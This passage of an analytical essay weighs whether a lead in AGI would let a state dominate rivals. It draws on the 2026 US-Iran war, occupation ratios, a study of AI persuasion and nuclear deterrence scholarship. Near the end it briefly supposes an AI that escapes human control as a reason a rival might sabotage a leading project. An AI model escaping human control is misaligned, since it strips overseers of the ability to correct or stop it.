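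Weisiger concludes that nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons. He writes that even a state with a reliable nuclear monopoly might not be able to use it to win everyday disputes.

Proponents can answer that these were limited wars. The United States never sent its whole strength to Vietnam or Afghanistan, because neither was worth it, and a state that thought the future of the world was at stake would not hold back. The Soviet war in Afghanistan weakens this answer a little, because Soviet forces fought with far less restraint, in a war that killed perhaps a million Afghans, and still withdrew after nine years. The Second World War supports it. The Allies fought total wars against Germany and Japan, occupied them and replaced their governments, and both countries became lasting allies of the United States.

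Those two occupations benefited from conditions that a future one might lack. Japan's emperor told his people to accept defeat, its civil service kept working, and fear of the Soviet Union gave both countries a reason to want American protection. The victories also took years of total war, which no government could risk against a rival with working nuclear weapons. The reply about limited wars therefore holds for non-nuclear states, but it holds for China or Russia only if the attacker first carries out a nearly perfect disarming strike.

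### The 2026 war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which had no nuclear weapons and much weaker forces. They killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, and later destroyed most of Iran's conventional navy. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026) lists the American objectives as destroying Iran's missiles and navy and preventing it from getting a nuclear weapon. President Trump also suggested the attack might weaken the government enough for Iranians to overthrow it.

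Iran answered with missiles and drones across the region and with attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Traffic through the strait, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war, nearly stopped. Brent crude rose from about $72 a barrel the day before the attack to about $118 at the end of March. In June the two governments signed a memorandum that promised Iran an end to the American naval blockade, waivers to sell its oil and, in a later final deal, a $300 billion reconstruction plan. These terms were generous for the side that had lost its leader and its fleet, but the agreement collapsed within weeks.

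Since then the war has been a contest of endurance. In August the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Months Into the Iran War* (2026) judged that Iran's government had "neither collapsed nor capitulated". It reported that Trump had threatened heavier attacks but backed down because the United States had too few interceptors to protect its allies and bases. By 1 December, Qatar was still trying to restart the talks and the strait was still in dispute, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

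Analysts disagree about who is winning, and the outcome could still change. *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) said in July that Iran was dictating the terms of the peace. The Washington Institute's *Iran Didn't Win the War* (2026) argues that Tehran is losing the longer contest. *The Victory of Asymmetry in the Iran War*, a Homeland Security Newswire commentary, says the narrow military aims were largely met but calls the overall record mixed. The blockade is also hurting Iran, where consumer prices in October were 88.7 percent higher than a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*. The same article reports that Gulf producers were again exporting about 80 percent as much oil as before the war, mostly in convoys under American protection.

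The war is strong evidence that killing leaders and winning battles doesn't automatically produce obedience. It is weaker evidence about what complete military victory would bring, because the United States did not achieve one. The White House said in April that it had "razed" Iran's missile arsenal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran’s Missile and Nuclear Programs*, the US Defense Intelligence Agency assessed that same month that Iran still had thousands of missiles and attack drones. Iran's bargaining power came from those surviving weapons and from its position beside the strait. Proponents of the dominance claim can argue that a superintelligence would have found the weapons, while critics can respond that leaders had again believed, or at least announced, a success that their own intelligence service did not confirm.

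### Halting a rival instead of ruling it

pimpale's definition of a decisive strategic advantage requires the "unilateral ability and plausible political will" to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. If a country's leaders are unwilling to do this, as they were during the American monopoly, the country has no decisive strategic advantage by this definition, though it could still have one by Bostrom's. The same weapon can therefore be decisive for one owner and useless to another. A pathogen that killed 99 percent of humanity might suit a terrorist group, but no democracy would use it.

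Including political will makes the definition more useful for forecasting, but it also builds part of the fourth step into the definition. Anyone who says that AGI would bring a decisive advantage in pimpale's sense has to argue about political will as well as weapons.

In another respect, pimpale requires less than Bostrom does. The winner need not govern anybody, because pimpale thinks a state that permanently stops its rivals' progress will eventually dominate. He thinks an enforceable treaty that set up a shared international AI project would also qualify, because the project's leaders would hold the advantage jointly. This version avoids the problem of occupation, which the United States failed to solve in Afghanistan.

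Air strikes still cannot easily stop a determined country from developing technology. Iran had restarted missile production in underground plants by September 2026, according to a press report cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Service also cites a forecast that Iran would rebuild its drone force within months. To make a halt permanent, the winner would have to keep watching every laboratory and data centre in the rival's territory, which would require either the rival's cooperation or something close to an occupation.

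### Automated occupation

AI might greatly reduce the number of troops an occupation needs. A common planning rule, which the US Army adopted in its 2006 counterinsurgency manual, is to have at least 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. For China's 1.4 billion people that would mean 28 million, which no country could send. If machines did 95 percent of the work, the number would fall to 1.4 million, roughly the size of the active American military. Fewer soldiers would also die, so the public at home would have less reason to demand a withdrawal. The weak states Arreguín-Toft studied often won by outlasting an opponent that grew tired of losing people, and that strategy might fail against machines.

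The rule is a crude guide. The United States occupied Japan with about five soldiers per 1,000 people because the Japanese cooperated, and larger ratios have failed where people did not cooperate. Machines could probably watch streets and find weapons better than soldiers can, but it's less clear that they could make people run the courts, teach the winner's version of history or stop passing secrets to each other. A winner would need most of this if it wanted a loyal government, but not if it only wanted the population to stay disarmed.

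Disarming a rival without bloodshed, as Bostrom imagines, has a similar limit. A threat to do so would be more credible than a nuclear threat, but the rival would still have its people, factories and reasons to resist.

### Superhuman persuasion

Weisiger doubts that an AI could persuade a rival's leaders or citizens to submit, though such persuasion would remove the need to disarm or occupy the rival. He writes that there is no perfect wording that would convince policymakers, soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests, and he expects that people who suspected AGI propaganda would resist harder.

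*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiments on how well current models persuade people. In 18,978 text conversations, 6,923 people talked with either an AI or a human persuader, mostly about British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points further. Among people who started out opposed, 48 percent supported the policy after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of humans.

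Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from producing more text. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

The effects also faded. In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. In a separate experiment, participants could keep a £1 bonus or give it to charity, and AI had raised far more than professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, the AI's effect on a new donation had disappeared.

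This is impressive persuasion, but making a government surrender would be much harder. The participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, and they talked to a stranger for about 14 minutes. A head of government has advisers whose job is to find flaws in arguments, colleagues who would remove a leader who surrendered the country, and strong reason to distrust an enemy's message. The AI's advantage was also smaller with people who already knew more about the issue.

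The study doesn't fully support Weisiger either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, though a label that said "from a hostile state" might have had a different effect. Participants were also very poor at noticing when a persuader's claims were false. The researchers did not test whether repeated conversations would add up to a lasting effect. A superintelligence might persuade far better than the models of 2025 and 2026, and it could talk to the same official every day for years. A rival that feared this could keep its officials away from foreign AI systems without losing much, unless its ministries already relied on them for their work.

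## Whether nuclear deterrence theory is determinist too

Many objections to AGI dominance rely on nuclear weapons. Critics say that a state with much worse AI could still protect itself, because some of its warheads would survive an attack. Proponents can reply that this is technological determinism too, since the critics assume that nuclear weapons will prevent any state from dominating, even though they deny that AGI will decide which state does.

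### The nuclear revolution

In 1946 the strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the main purpose of armed forces had so far been to win wars, but from now on must be to avert them. The political scientist Stephen Walt, in *Rethinking the "Nuclear Revolution"*, names Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz among the scholars who developed this idea into a theory. D'Ambruoso (2021) notes in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution* that Jervis used the word "revolution" literally. Before nuclear weapons, a larger force gave a state more bargaining power and a better chance of winning. Once both rivals have a second-strike capability, a larger arsenal gains a state almost nothing.

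According to *Just Like Yesterday?* (Avey, 2023), the theorists expected major war to become very unlikely because neither side could win one. Arms races would waste money, and allies and strategic territory would matter less because they couldn't change the result. Crises would become rare because their outcomes depend on resolve, and the state defending what it already has usually cares more. The theorists also expected this stalemate to last.

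Waltz went furthest. He had once treated nuclear weapons as a secondary cause of stability, behind the division of the world between two great powers. According to E-International Relations, he later saw them as the greatest force for peace in the world. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) quotes his claim that the probability of major war between nuclear states "approaches zero", which he thought leaders could work out by "easy calculations".

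On this view, the character of leaders would matter little. Suppose a cautious leader thinks the harm from nuclear retaliation would be 1,000 times the benefit of a successful attack, and an ambitious one thinks it would be only 100 times the benefit. The cautious leader should attack only if the chance of retaliation is below about 0.1 percent, and the ambitious one only if it is below about 1 percent. If the real chance is 30 percent, neither should attack.

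### What kind of determinism it is

Nuclear deterrence theory concerns the effects of a technology, not its development. Waltz's version is close to hard determinism because he expected nuclear weapons to restrain almost any government that had them. He also welcomed their gradual spread. Harrington, drawing on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, objects that Waltz turned the violence of nuclear weapons into a source of security "in the guise of an apolitical theory". Critics of AGI strategists make much the same objection.

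Jervis's version is less determinist because human error is part of his explanation. He argued that escalation "can occur although no one wants it to", so leaders have reason to avoid even limited wars. If leaders had perfect control of their forces, two nuclear states could fight a limited war, each confident that the other would not commit suicide by escalating.

The danger of unintended escalation varies from case to case. In 1999 India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought a war at Kargil in the Himalayas. Avey cites research that found the danger was low there, partly because of the location and because the two sides had clear limits and ways to communicate. Nuclear weapons did not prevent the war, though fear of their use probably helped to keep it small.

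The deterrence argument against AGI dominance is therefore a conditional forecast, much like the claim it opposes. Critics of that claim say neither side will conquer the other if both sides' weapons can survive an attack, while proponents say a side with a large enough lead in AI will conquer the other. The critics have better evidence, since no two nuclear-armed states have fought a major war in about eighty years. But few pairs of states have both had nuclear weapons, and Avey reports mixed results from statistical studies that account for other causes of peace.

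### Why the superpowers kept competing

If the full theory were right, the United States and the Soviet Union should have lost interest in their arms race once both had secure arsenals. In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green found that the United States kept trying to get ahead between 1969 and 1979. It built weapons that could destroy Soviet missiles and made plans for a long nuclear war. It also used arms control to limit the number of missiles, a contest it feared the Soviet Union would win, while leaving itself free to improve their quality.

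In *Book Review Roundtable*, which Mahnken introduces, Green gives three reasons why sensible leaders would do this:

- Both sides may believe they are defending the status quo, as they might over Taiwan today, so neither expects to back down.
- New technology can weaken the stalemate, so each side has reason to look for a way out and to worry that the other will find one.
- A leader who wrongly believes he has a military advantage will take more risks than one who correctly sees a stalemate. Each side therefore tries to influence what the other believes.

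A government that merely believed its AI had made it superior could gain bargaining power this way, but the crisis would also become more dangerous.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist who reviewed the book, objected that Jervis and Waltz were giving advice, not predicting what governments would do. Waltz himself complained of "decades of fuzzy thinking in high places". Sagan's objection is a fair defence against the charge of determinism, since people can ignore advice. Green answered that the advice still implies a prediction, because any leader who departed from it would count as irrational. His documents suggest that American leaders had reasons for what they did.

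Sagan also thought that Green overestimated how much control civilian leaders had. In the 1980s, officials discovered that military planners had defined "city" so that a strike meant to spare Soviet cities would have destroyed them. A president with a far better AI could face a similar problem if the people carrying out his orders interpreted them differently from what he intended.

Green's history weakens the argument that nuclear rivals could safely ignore each other's progress in AI, because the superpowers did not ignore each other's progress in missiles. But he thinks the United States only came close to escaping the stalemate. Jasen Castillo, another reviewer, is more willing to believe that the United States could have avoided complete destruction, but he adds that even limited nuclear attacks might have caused tens of millions of casualties and left it little bargaining advantage.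 Green replied that nobody can know in advance how much superiority is enough to make a rival back down.

Proponents can also find some support in the roundtable. Green says the largest improvements in America's ability to destroy Soviet weapons came from small refinements, such as more accurate missiles and quieter submarines. More recently, a new fuse made an existing warhead much more effective against fixed targets. AI could plausibly speed up many such refinements, and armed forces would need less retraining for them than for an entirely new weapon.

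### Better accuracy and better sensors

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press go further than Green. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017), they argue that nuclear deterrence is "neither automatic nor permanent". States protect their weapons by hardening them, hiding them or having many of them, and Lieber and Press think all three methods have become less reliable.

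Their best evidence concerns hardening. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, their policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017. If an attacker fired two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeded or failed independently, about 166 silos would survive on average at the 1985 rate and two at the 2017 rate. Better guidance and navigation produced this change, without anything like AGI.

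But silos don't move, and the attacker knows where they are. The evidence that attackers can find hidden weapons is weaker. Lieber and Press point to better sensors but accept that finding mobile weapons "remains a major challenge" and that states can still deploy arsenals that would survive. They expect a widening gap between strong nuclear states, which can protect their weapons, and weaker ones, which will struggle to do so.

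In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines had become vulnerable. This objection matters if China or Russia leads in AI, but it is less relevant to whether an American lead would threaten Chinese submarines, which may be easier to find.

### Lieber's two positions

Lieber's *War and the Engineers* (2008) argues for "the primacy of politics over technology" and against offense-defense theory, the view that war becomes more likely when technology favours attackers and less likely when it favours defenders. Lieber tested the theory on railways and tanks, which were supposed to help attackers, and on modern firearms and nuclear weapons, which were supposed to help defenders. *Grasping the Technological Peace* (Lieber, 2000), an earlier article on the same four cases,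 concludes that beliefs about which side technology favours "have little effect on the likelihood of war".

This can be reconciled with his later warnings about sensors and accuracy, because the book is mainly about why states go to war, while his work with Press is about whether a nuclear arsenal would survive an attack. Someone can believe both that politics determines what states want and that technology affects what they can get. If the same is true of AGI, a large lead might make conquest possible without making the leading state want it.

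The two positions aren't fully consistent. Avey quotes Lieber and Press as writing that nuclear weapons had a "huge impact" by helping to prevent war between great powers. If so, at least one technology has made war much less likely, which seems to contradict the book. In their policy brief, Lieber and Press also call arms racing "nearly inevitable" in the new era and attribute this to technological trends.

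Critics of AGI dominance who want to use both Lieber's thesis in *War and the Engineers* and the argument from organizational friction have to reject one of Lieber's main premises. Damon Coletta, reviewing the book, points out that Lieber separates equipment from the organization and doctrine needed to use it. Lieber justifies this partly by saying that powerful armed forces quickly learn to make the best use of new equipment. Proponents of AGI dominance need much the same assumption to get from a lead in AI to a working force. Coletta doubts it, citing research on how much the German army had to reorganize and experiment between the world wars before its success in 1940.

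### Whether every innovation meets a counter

Critics face a similar problem if they treat Gady's claim that no superweapon has lacked an antidote as a law and also rely on nuclear deterrence to last. A secure second-strike force is itself a military innovation. If every innovation meets a counter, someone will eventually find a counter to hidden nuclear weapons, and Lieber and Press think this has begun. If second-strike forces are an exception, superintelligence might be one too.

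The historical record supports a presumption that a new military innovation will eventually be countered. Suppose a historian lists 30 major military innovations, all of which were eventually countered. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance that an unbroken run will continue, gives a probability of 31/32, or about 97 percent, that the next one will be too. But the rule assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, and all 30 were contests between human organizations, with no superintelligence on either side.

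Such a list would also be biased, because a state has to survive a new weapon before it can develop a countermeasure. Historians may include countermeasures that arrived only after the war was lost, or that another country developed. They may also disagree about what counts as a countermeasure. For example, the Soviet Union responded to the American atomic bomb by building its own, which deterred attack but could not stop a bomb from destroying a city.

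The presumption would fail if the leader could overcome each countermeasure faster than its rival could field the next, or could win before its rival responded. Peacetime exercises could provide some evidence. If a navy let its own submarine crews try every trick they could think of, and an AI-guided search still found every submarine month after month, critics should stop presuming that submarines can adapt in time.

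Critics have a better reply based on the physics of detection, which is the same whether a person or a machine is searching. In the simplest case, sound from a submarine spreads evenly in all directions and weakens with the square of the distance. If a submarine gives off a quarter as much sound, a sensor can detect it from only half as far away. Each sensor then covers a quarter of the area, so the searcher needs four times as many.

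This advantage is limited because it depends on the submarine becoming quieter faster than sensors improve, and the searcher may find a signal other than sound. A silo in a known place has no such physical advantage, and a computer network has much less of one, since an attacker who finds one flaw may be able to use it everywhere at once. The physical argument is therefore strongest for submarines on patrol and is not a general reason to expect a counter to every use of AGI.

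### Which arguments need the theory

The main arguments against AGI dominance depend on nuclear theory to very different degrees:

| Argument | What it needs from nuclear theory |
|---|---|
| A nuclear state need not worry about its rival's lead in AI | The full theory, including a stalemate that lasts |
| The leader could not force a nuclear rival to disarm or accept foreign rule | Some weapons would probably survive, and the leader would fear them |
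| A disarming strike has to be nearly perfect | Even a few surviving warheads would do unacceptable harm |
| A rival might sabotage the leading project | Nothing, and the full theory makes it less likely |
| Armed forces take years to use new technology well | Nothing |
| Opponents adapt to new conventional weapons | Nothing |
| Military victory doesn't guarantee obedience | Nothing |

Green's history counts mainly against the argument that nuclear states need not worry. It also weakens Fearon's flat statement that AGI will not repeal the nuclear revolution, since technology put the stalemate at risk even during the Cold War. The argument about disarming a rival or ruling it requires much less. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes the most optimistic view, that even a vulnerable arsenal deters because an attacker can't rule out retaliation.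 Lieber and Press reject that view for wartime. According to Avey, they think a small, vulnerable arsenal discourages attack in peacetime but becomes a prime target once fighting starts.

Predictions of sabotage are hard to reconcile with the full theory. If China were certain that its nuclear weapons would always protect it, it would have little military reason to sabotage an American AI project. A critic who predicts sabotage therefore assumes that China has some doubt about its deterrent or fears something else, such as an AI that escapes human control.

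If AI ended nuclear deterrence, the arguments that don't depend on nuclear theory would still apply, but they would support a weaker conclusion. Slow procurement can delay a dominant force without preventing it. Popular resistance can make a conquered country hard to govern, but it may not restore that country's army or its nuclear weapons.
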